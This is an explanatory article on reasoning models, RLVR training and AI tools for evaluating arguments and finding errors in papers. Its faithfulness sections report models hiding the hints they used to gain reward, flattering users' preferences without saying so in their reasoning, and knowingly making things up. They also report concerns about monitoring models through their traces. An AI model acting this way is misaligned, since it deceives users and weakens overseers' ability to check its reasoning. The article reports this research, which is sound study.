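# Reasoning Models and Automated Argument Evaluation

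## What evaluating an argument involves, and why hopes rose after 2024

Automated argument evaluation is the use of computer programs to judge whether the reasons given for a claim support it. Researchers have worked on it for decades, mostly with modest results. Interest grew after September 2024, when the American company OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own, R1, in January 2025. Much of the reward in this training comes from problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding, and the models improved very quickly on those problems. Some people hoped that a model able to find flaws in a proof could also find them in a policy paper. Others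 doubted it because most policy papers have no answer key.

### Arguments and what can go wrong with them

An argument, in the logician's sense, is a group of statements in which some, the premises, serve as reasons for another, the conclusion. Here is a short one:

> The library closes on public holidays. Today is a public holiday. So the library is closed today.

This argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Validity does not depend on whether the premises are in fact true, so the argument would still be valid on an ordinary Tuesday, when its second premise would be false. It would be unsound that day, because a sound argument is valid and has only true premises.

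Someone might instead argue that today is a public holiday because the library closes on public holidays and is closed today. Every statement in this argument may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since a burst pipe would also close the library. A program that only checked whether each statement was true would miss this error.

Few real arguments are this tidy. If the library *usually* closes on public holidays, the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and an evaluator has to say how likely. People also leave premises out. Someone who argues that the library should open on public holidays, because that is when working people have time to read, has left out at least one premise, that the readers' gain outweighs the staff's lost day off. The evaluator therefore has to notice that a passage contains an argument and lay out its parts, including the unstated ones,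 before judging how well each step holds and deciding how to respond. A mistake early on affects every later step, so even a careful verdict is worth very little if the argument was reconstructed wrongly.

### Three jobs for AI

Proponents have three different jobs in mind for AI here, and a system could be good at one and poor at another.

Checking an argument means asking whether, as it stands, its premises are true and its conclusion follows. Steelmanning means writing the strongest honest argument for a position, including one the writer rejects. A common failure is to write a version that the position's own defenders would not recognise. An argument audit works systematically through the claims, calculations, inferences and assumptions in a whole document, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate. The auditor must also judge which errors matter, because an audit that lists many trivial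 slips is inadequate if it misses the one assumption on which the result depends.

Some questions have an agreed check. Anyone can redo a sum, run a software test or visit the library to see whether it is open. The check supplies ground truth, an independent standard of what is correct, that researchers can use to test an evaluator. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and for which no agreed check settles the answer, such as whether the library should open on public holidays. Some contested questions concern facts that no one can establish, and others depend on values.

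A single document often contains both errors that can be checked and conclusions that people dispute. If an auditor finds a wrong sum in a paper on immigration policy, everyone can agree that the sum is wrong and still disagree about immigration. Finding the error is a real success, but it is weak evidence that the same auditor can evaluate the paper's conclusion.

### Earlier hopes

Computational argumentation, the academic field closest to this subject, developed in the 1990s. One branch studies formal systems in which arguments attack one another and a mathematical rule determines which are accepted. Another, argument mining, trains programs to identify premises and conclusions in ordinary text. The best-known public attempt at automated argument was IBM's Project Debater, which argued for preschool subsidies in San Francisco in February 2019 against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater.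 Natarajan won the audience vote, which measured how persuasive the speeches were, not whether their arguments were sound.

Ought, a non-profit research group, studied soundness more directly by testing whether people could evaluate a long argument together if each of them saw only a small piece of it. Ought (2020) used film reviews by the American critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was right or at least 90% sure was wrong. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, forming a small tree. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the steps. Each judge saw only one step and gave a probability that it held. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

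Without evidence, participants guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. With two-level trees, accuracy reached 69% over 49 claims. A claim that passed was true 91% of the time, although only 42% of the true claims passed. The tree figures come from the most favourable settings, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. Under two other ways of pooling the judges' probabilities, accuracy was 59% and 55%. Different judges often disagreed about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

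In one mistake, judges accepted the false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims seemed to support it: the film was political, it criticised Chinese Communism, its reception was politically charged, and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because that expert could reply only with quotations, which cannot show what a review leaves out. Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence of this sort, so breaking the argument into subclaims had still left them with the hardest part of the judging.

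All the judges were people. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* explains that the experiments were meant to test whether certain proposals for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions could work. These proposals rely on breaking hard judgements into easier ones. The obvious next step was to replace the human judges with language models, which required models that could judge well enough.

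### Understanding and building

Forethought's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, explains why models might become good at other things before they become good at evaluating arguments. It is dated 23 August 2024, shortly before o1 appeared. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, and it uses "epistemics" to mean how people and institutions form their beliefs.

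Finnveden expects AI to become more capable in general, and the essay is about which abilities should grow faster than others. It compares "understanding", which covers forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, with "building", which covers coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that the world is safer if understanding advances faster, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse that better understanding could help people avoid.

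Why might the two come apart at all? Finnveden gives four differences:

- Building usually has better empirical feedback. Code runs or it crashes.
- Precise mathematical models are usually easier to make for building, and more helpful there.
- Technology tends to be specialised and modular, while understanding depends more on pulling together messy evidence from many disciplines.
- Technology is usually less political, while people who are trying to understand something more often have to correct for political bias.

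Finnveden grants exceptions to all four. Only the first is strictly about feedback, but the others make good feedback harder to replace when it is missing. A developer who has no test for a policy analysis can ask human raters to score it, but on a political subject the raters' own politics influence their scores. The essay also argues that it is easy to measure whether a system changed someone's mind, but much harder to measure whether the change was towards the truth. A system trained on the easy measure may get better at persuading people without getting better at leading them to the truth.

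In forecasting, feedback becomes scarcer as questions look further ahead. For questions about tomorrow's news, Finnveden imagines AI systems writing the questions, answering them and scoring the answers a day later, in quantities large enough to train on. Events one to twelve months away would provide less data, but still enough to find out which kinds of reasoning tend to produce better forecasts. Beyond a year there would be no ground truth to train on, and developers would have to rely on human feedback. Finnveden proposes using the one-to-twelve-month range to learn which sorts of argument lead people to accurate forecasts. Researchers would state the lessons in a form that humans can understand (such as "arguments from analogy tend to do badly") and apply them to longer-range forecasts. Whether the lessons would carry over is an empirical question, and a similar one arises for every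 attempt to move from checkable problems to contested ones.

In the essay, Finnveden advises people to do work that will last. Work on AI can become obsolete because of what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that methods that use more computing power tend eventually to beat methods with human knowledge built in. It can also be overtaken by companies with far more money and their own reasons to solve the problem. So Finnveden advises against, for example, trying to make AI agents generally better, which industry will do anyway. Finnveden favours projects such as generating forecasting questions automatically, and running experiments on which kinds of argument and which ways of dividing up a problem help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify. These experiments would be close to what Ought had tried with its film reviews.

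o1 fits this picture rather well. A large company spent a great deal of computing power on tasks with ready feedback, and "building" leapt ahead.

### From o1 to the design sketches

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (large language models), which compared it with GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI also had people compare anonymous answers to difficult open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview, an early version, by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks. Arguments in ordinary prose are more like the tasks on which o1-preview showed no advantage.

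*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described the same pattern in R1-Zero, a first version of R1 that was rewarded only for correct final answers and correct formatting. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its writing and open-domain question answering remained limited, and DeepSeek added further training stages to produce R1. DeepSeek released the models to the public, along with several smaller ones, so that outsiders could build on them.

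People soon tried such models on arguments and analyses. Volunteers in the Black Spatula Project looked for errors in scientific papers, and the makers of RoastMyPost built a tool that critiques essays. In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* that people worried about catastrophic risk should speed up useful applications of AI, such as fact-checking, forecasting and help with philosophy, rather than wait for the market to supply them. They thought that getting a protective tool even a few months sooner could matter if it then arrived before the danger it guards against. They put particular weight on good ways of scoring a task, because a score gives developers a target and can allow automated training.

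Manifund, a funding platform, and Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, ran the one-day AI for Epistemics hackathon, also in 2025. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports about 40 participants, nine judged projects and three winners, who split $10,000. One winning entry highlighted the passages in an essay that its commenters disputed. Another helped users make decisions by filling in a table of options and weighted factors. The third, by Panda Smith and Charlie George of Elicit, looked for errors serious enough to justify retracting published research.

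The organisers acknowledged that they had hoped for more entries, that two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, and that few projects had a clear path to real use. They also thought that judging by live demonstration rewarded flashiness over usefulness. The retraction tool drew praise because its makers had run it on 100 papers, not just one or two that happened to work. But a user who commented on the forum copy of *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* got a 90% retraction score for a paper whose analysis the tool otherwise rated as mostly fine, and 85% on a second run. Later attempts produced error messages. One user's experience with a prototype built in eight hours is little evidence of what a finished tool could do, but a false alarm of that size would matter a good deal to the paper's author.

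The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that helps start new organisations, then paid people to work on such tools for longer. Its *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* ran for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000, according to the fellowship's listing. Fellows were to scope and build pilot projects, which could lead to further support or a new organisation. Several of those projects have continued, some with the foundation's backing, according to a reply to readers in Forethought's newsletter. In 2026, the foundation ran a competition on disputed questions of fact.

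Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), published on 25 December, proposed five tools for public discussion. The one closest to argument checking is "rhetoric highlighting", a layer over whatever a person is reading or writing that marks fallacies, selective quotation, buried assumptions and misused citations. The software would split a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, run classifiers trained on different kinds of rhetorical fault, estimate how much each fault matters, and choose which ones to show. Forethought also made a rough price estimate, based on a reader who covers about 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), come to 3 million tokens for an hour's reading. At the prices of the time, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens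 or hundreds of dollars, which is too much for most people's daily reading but cheap for a document that thousands will read.

Another proposed tool would score public figures on the accuracy of their past statements. For statements on controversial subjects, Forethought's best guess is to let users name the sources they trust or to mark the subject as controversial. Either way, the tool would not settle the contested question itself. Forethought's overview of the whole series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), adds personal decision aids, forecasting, negotiation and the verification of agreements. All of these are proposals, and Forethought expects some of the eventual tools to look quite different.

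### What changed

Hopes began to rise before o1, so reasoning models did not start the revival they are often credited with. Finnveden's essay predates o1 and already pointed to research from earlier in 2024 on forecasting with language models. The word "revival" does fit the people involved, since Andreas Stuhlmüller, William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and Owain Evans all worked on Ought's experiment with film reviews and were all at the hackathon, where Saunders and Rachbach built a tool for screening grant proposals.

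Most proponents do not single out reasoning models when they explain why the time was right. According to Manifund, Stuhlmüller, who opened the hackathon, gave two reasons. Models had become good enough and cheap enough to use at scale, for example to check every sentence of a document or review all scientific papers. Software had also become far easier to build, so a participant could paste a project description into Cursor, an AI coding program, and soon have a working demonstration. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* credited "modern AI systems" in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt based their case on rapid AI progress as a whole, though they noted that applications may now improve when a user uses more computing power to run them, a property that o1 had made prominent.

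Smith credits reasoning models most clearly, having expected "modern reasoning models" to catch some fraudulent or bad papers pretty easily and been surprised by how many turned up. Another participant, Tilman Bayer, used a Google reasoning model to look for the points that disagreements between two *New York Times* columnists depended on. The descriptions of the other seven projects do not mention reasoning models, and one of those projects tried to make GPT-4.5, an ordinary chat model, argue back. This is weak evidence either way, because by 2025 many of the models that people called "good enough" were reasoning models, and builders may not have cared how the models got that way. Still, reasoning models most clearly deserve credit for finding errors in technical work, while price and ease of building explain why so many other kinds of tool appeared at once.

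Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) says that two years earlier the main obstacle was the quality of the underlying models, but that now it is more often that nobody has done the development work. It says with fair confidence that people could build several very useful applications with existing models but have not. This is an informed judgement by people who want the tools built, and they do not back it with measurements. The question was still open at Forethought in April 2026, when Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discussed in the podcast *AI for civilizational sanity* whether language models are now good enough for tools that meaningfully improve public discourse.

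If AI comes to do most of the development work as well, Forethought expects the bottleneck to shift again, to computing power, trust and ground truth. People tend to adopt tools they trust and to trust tools that others have adopted, so a mediocre early product could become hard to displace. Coding agents are good partly because programmers can test what works, and forecasters can at least wait to see whether their predictions come true. Many other tools could become fairly useful by relying on the underlying model's generally sensible judgements, but they would be hard to make excellent without ground truth.

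Forethought's hardest case is conceptual research, because people are poor at telling, in the moment, whether a new distinction has made a problem clearer or only feels as if it has. If developers train a system on what readers find helpful, they may get one that is very good at producing that feeling. They could pay experts to judge more carefully, but expert judgment becomes relatively more expensive as machines take over the rest of the work. They could also use AI systems as judges, but would then need to find out whether the first judges' errors shrink or grow as later systems learn from those judges.

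## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a reasoning model

R1 and similar models are trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program computes a verifiable reward by checking the final answer, for instance against an answer key or a set of software tests. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu et al., 2026) contrasts this with the score from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to rate whole responses without seeing a reference answer. A reward model can rate almost any response, including an essay, but the model being trained may learn to exploit its mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when a reward model was used to make R1 more helpful, the reward rose while performance on programming-contest problems fell. For mathematics, code and logic, R1's training relied on automatic checks.

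OpenAI has published much less about how it trained o1, so R1-Zero, the first version of R1, is the better example to follow.

### One training step

R1-Zero began as a base model, which had learned only to continue text, mostly from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek gave it a template that asked for reasoning followed by an answer, with no advice on how to reason. In each training step, the model received 32 problems and wrote 16 responses to each. It picks its words partly at random, so the 16 responses usually differ. Each contains a reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought: the intermediate steps the model writes before its final answer.

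A program then gave each answer a 1 or a 0. For math problems, it compared the final answer with the reference answer, and for coding problems, it ran the submitted code on test cases. Answers also earned a reward for putting the trace and the answer between the right markers, but this reward had no effect on the next step when all 16 answers earned it. DeepSeek left proofs, the part of mathematics most like ordinary argument, out of R1's training problems because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

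The next calculation compares each answer with the others in its group:

> A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) come from all the answers to the same problem. The result, A_i, is the answer's advantage. Training makes the words of an answer slightly more likely on similar problems if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. A cap on each update and a small penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

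Every step in a trace shares one advantage, so training encourages or discourages a brilliant step and a pointless detour equally. This works because, over many traces, steps that appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones become more likely. An older algorithm, PPO, instead trains another network to predict an answer's score when it is only partly written. DeepSeek's researchers thought this prediction was especially hard for long traces, because the model may later take back what it wrote earlier.

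### A worked example

Suppose a weak model has to write 16/64 in lowest terms. It produces eight answers; two are 1/4 and six are wrong. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. Two scores lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

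Other groups of eight would give different numbers:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none are right | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none are wrong |

A rare success or rare failure has a large effect on the update. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean. The formula then divides zero by zero, but in practice trainers treat the advantage as zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. A problem is therefore useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always.

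Of the two traces that reach the correct answer, one divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16. The other crosses out the 6 in each number, which leaves 1/4. Crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify fractions, but this trace also earns the full +1.73. On 16/65 the same trick gives 1/5, which is wrong, so training on that problem would push the model away from it. RLVR thus tends to remove bad reasoning only when it leads to wrong answers on the training problems.

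The arithmetic also implies that training can reinforce only what the model already produces now and then. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares base models with versions trained this way. Readers picked out the decisive step in a correct answer from the trained model, and other readers looked for that step in the base model's attempts. On a sample of problems that the base models solved only some of the time, they found all 26 decisive steps they looked for, 25 of them in correct answers. In another set of 25 steps, the base models had stated 17 without carrying them through and had used the other 8 correctly but made mistakes elsewhere. On this evidence, training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do.

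However, training may improve more than reliability. If it improved only reliability, a base model should catch up given many tries at each problem. Yin and colleagues gave small models up to 32 tries at problems from three years of the AIME mathematics exam, and the trained versions stayed ahead throughout. A base model might still catch up after several hundred tries.

### Longer traces and second thoughts

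DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Its AIME score climbed steeply over that time, and taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the final score further, to 86.7%. The traces grew steadily longer, although length itself was not rewarded. The model also began to review its work and try other approaches. In one trace, partway through an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

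To measure the change, the researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. OpenAI (2024) similarly reports in its system card for o1 (a safety report that accompanies a model) that training taught the model to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.

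These numbers need careful interpretation, because a longer trace will contain more of the ten words even if the model reflects no more often per page. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer at about step 8,200, close to when "wait" became much more common. The base model had probably been trained on a good deal of similar reasoning, since its training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models. And a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Still, the habits became more common as accuracy rose, and the reward depended almost entirely on right answers, so they probably helped or at least did little harm.

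Reasoning models interested people who wanted help with arguments because checking an argument involves much the same steps as checking algebra. A critic looks for the step that fails, considers other explanations of the same facts (a burst pipe could also close the library), and goes back when a conclusion looks odd. Earlier chat models often wrote a fluent answer straight through and then defended it. A model that had learned to check its own algebra seemed better suited to finding faults in someone else's essay, although whether the habit carries over is a separate question.

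R1's writing style may have raised expectations too high. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of these traces in a natural, conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more the same way, and trained R1 on the results. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero did. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

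### Right answers from bad arguments

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for answers that a model had guessed, recalled or found by search when the problem called for a derivation. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers were reached this way. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the share was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on the hardest set.

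A panel of three language models did most of the judging. As a check, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with them about 75% of the time. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions, so the true shortcut rates are probably somewhat higher.

But a shortcut in this sense can still be a sound argument. In one of the paper's examples, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. The model estimated their size by taking a sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. The argument is sound because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Other shortcuts, such as stating a general rule after checking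 a few examples, would be serious faults in a policy paper.

The results also do not show that RLVR causes the problem. GPT-4.1, an older model that was not trained to reason at length, had the highest rate of shortcuts, and newer models in the same family usually took fewer than their predecessors. But RLVR does not remove all shortcuts, as one would expect from the arithmetic. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined this during training, using GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning behind correct answers. The reasoning was generally good on problems that the model found easy from the start. On problems that it struggled to learn, the reasoning behind its occasional correct answers was poor and did not improve, although each of those answers earned a reward.

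*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies traces in which a model jumps to the right answer from steps that do not lead there. Lucky guesses cannot explain many of these jumps, because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The researchers asked models for the answer alone, with no reasoning, and found the right one among the models' top candidates for 83% of the problems with such a jump. The model often had access to the answer already and did not reach it through the written argument.

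However, according to *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of traces with at least one step that was unfaithful to the text still ended in the right answer. Sometimes the model relied on outside knowledge that happened to agree with the answer key. In other cases it corrected the error, as it should. A reward for the final answer is the same in both cases.

### Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer

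A trace can also be misleading about how the model reached its answer, even if every step is sound. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. In 2024, OpenAI said that whether o1's traces were faithful was an open research question. The traces were still informative. OpenAI used another model to check about 100,000 responses for deception, and that model flagged 0.17% of them, including 43 in which the trace gave evidence that o1 was aware of making something up.

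Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness more directly in 2025, in an experiment that Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts and extends. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, since a faithful trace should then mention the hint. The six types of hint included a suggested answer, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a long, careful-looking trace was not necessarily faithful.

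The Anthropic team also tested further outcome-based reinforcement learning. This training made disclosure somewhat more common at first, but the improvement levelled off. When the training led a model to use hints to collect reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 do not hold for reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Disclosure also varied by type of hint. When models had gone along with a suggested answer, they disclosed it 53.9% of the time, which was below average. This weakness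 matters in an evaluator of arguments because people who ask for an evaluation often make clear what they hope to hear.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, came closer to contested questions. They gave 15 models information about a user's political, ethical or other leanings, then asked for help with a matter where those leanings favored one side, such as a county board's vote on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. All 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to suit the user when they had to infer the preference, from emails for example, than when a summary stated it. They were also less likely to do so when the information came through a software tool than when it came in the user's own message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not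 reliably make them record such decisions more often.

How much the preference changed the answers is less certain. Between 43% and 58% of the answers in each condition took the user's side, but a model that ignored the user and always favoured the same side of an issue would score about half, because the researchers used both sides equally. They reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model had not taken a firm position without the information.

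*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to hint tests more generally, arguing that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. No trace records everything that affected an answer, and leaving out an influence is different from giving a false account. This is a fair objection to reading the 25% as a rate of dishonesty. The objection matters less to someone relying on a verdict about an argument, because they would want to know if a remark about the user's beliefs had changed the verdict.

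Another test avoids the objection by changing the trace itself. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut traces short at successive points and measured how much the model's answer changed. If it hardly changes, the model had reached the answer before writing its reasons. They also checked whether a second model could work out the answer from the trace without the question. They used RLVR to train a small model (3 billion parameters) on 40 kinds of puzzle. After training, the trace affected the answer less on 19 of them, and on 17 the second model was less able to work out the answer from the trace.

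The losses were mostly on puzzles that did not need written reasoning. On puzzles where the trace ended up with little influence, a model that learned to answer directly did about as well. Where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, both measures reliably improved. Yu and colleagues also reversed much of the loss, either by first training the model on a few good traces or by adding the two measures to the reward. So the problem comes from rewarding only the outcome. Developers may need to fix it, since Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all raised concerns about how well people can monitor their newest models through their traces.

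An unfaithful trace is sometimes harmless. If a model reports that a table adds up to 98 instead of 100, anyone can check the sum, so it doesn't matter how the model found the error. Faithfulness matters most when readers can't check the reasons and must partly trust the model's judgement.

### Checking every step

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the whole argument. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so it would reject crossing out the sixes. This check is as automatic as comparing a result with an answer key, but it also covers the reasoning, so it removes DeepSeek's reason for leaving proofs out.

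On 20 November 2026, less than two years after R1, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and it was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to referee by reading, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

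Verifiers checked four things about the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean statement of the hypothesis had to mean what mathematicians mean by it, the files had to compile, the final theorem had to be exactly that statement, and the proof had to be valid. Computers did nearly all of this work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that a kernel written independently of Lean's own accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further checks, which found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and confirmed a more general theorem about a family of related functions.

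The first of the four checks needed human experts, because a kernel cannot verify that a formal statement means what people intended. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, since the statement is short and specialists had already vetted it. For an argument about immigration policy, experts would have to check the formal statement of every premise, and Lean could not establish whether the premises were true.

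The proof shows how far AI can now go on problems whose solutions can be checked completely. It is less informative about RLVR, because the checks establish that the proof is correct but not how Claude became able to find it. The checks also do little to help people understand the proof. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation for human readers with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

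## Finding errors in scientific papers

Hardly any scientific papers are written in a form that Lean can check. They mix calculations with tables, images, descriptions of experiments and ordinary prose, so reviewers have to find mistakes by reading. In 2024, reviewers missed a mistake in a study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The researchers estimated that the utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms of one flame retardant a day. They used a daily safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, the limit is 7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms, but they wrote 42,000. The estimated exposure therefore appeared to be 83% of the limit instead of about 8%, and many people threw their utensils away after alarming news reports.

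In December 2024, Steve Newman, who writes about AI, started the Black Spatula Project to find out how many errors language models could detect in scientific papers, how serious those errors were, and which models and instructions worked best. By early 2025, volunteers had analysed about 500 papers, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which summarises a report in the journal *Nature*. A second project, YesNoError, had run its software on more than 37,000 papers in two months. It listed the papers it flagged on its website, but people had not yet checked most of them.

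### From a PDF to a confirmed error

Error checkers of this kind work in roughly the same way. A program first extracts the paper's text, tables and formulas. This is difficult because most papers are PDF files, which record how a page looks but not how a formula is built. The Black Spatula volunteers preferred to work from the LaTeX source code that many mathematicians and physicists write their papers in. An extraction error can look just like an author's error. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the extraction software dropped the square root from a correct formula, and the model then reported the formula as a mistake.

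The next step is to prompt a reasoning model to look for particular kinds of error. The Black Spatula Project's list includes wrong calculations, unsuitable methods, unsupported conclusions, tables that don't match the text, and invalid citations. YesNoError had several agents based on o1 look for different kinds of error in parallel, then used a language model to combine their reports.

A single run of a model misses many errors. Since the model's responses vary, another run may catch something new, but it will also add false alarms. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each run lists 10 possible problems and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. Ten runs would then catch a critical error about once, and someone would have to read about 100 suggestions to find it.

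For this reason, many checkers include a cross-check. Bianchi and colleagues use a second model to re-examine each flag and discard those it classifies as mistaken. Google's tool is more elaborate. One agent divides the paper into segments by theme and assigns more computing power to the difficult ones. Other agents each examine one segment closely, with access to the full paper, so that they don't all focus on the same pages. A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch theorems or papers that the other agents have invented.

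Someone who knows the field then decides whether the remaining flags are right. Newman told *Nature* that finding such people was the project's biggest bottleneck, and YesNoError planned to reward them with a cryptocurrency. Computing cost only between 15 cents and several dollars per paper.

### Why most flags can be wrong

*Nature* put the Black Spatula Project's rate of false alarms at about 10%. Whether that is good depends on what it is 10% of.

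Researchers usually describe a checker with two numbers. Recall is the share of the real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error. A checker catches 70% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950:

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
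| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is 35/50, or 70%. Precision is 35/130, or 27%, so almost three out of four flags are wrong. The checker rarely flags a sound paper, but most of its flags are still wrong because there are 19 sound papers for every faulty one. If an expert needs two hours to settle each flag, the 130 flags will take 260 hours, including 190 hours on papers with nothing seriously wrong.

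In general, if p is the share of papers with a serious error, r is the recall and f is the share of sound papers that the checker wrongly flags, then

> precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Raising recall to 100% would improve precision to only 34%. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of sound papers instead of 10%, precision would rise to 79%, even if it still missed 30% of the errors. A developer who wants people to act on the flags should usually reduce false alarms first.

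The Black Spatula Project's precision was an excellent 90% if a tenth of its flags were wrong. But it could have been as low as in the example if the project's checkers wrongly flagged a tenth of sound papers.

### The tests of spring 2025

Models could find some planted errors even before o1. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Liu and Shah inserted one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors. Human reviewers often miss planted errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

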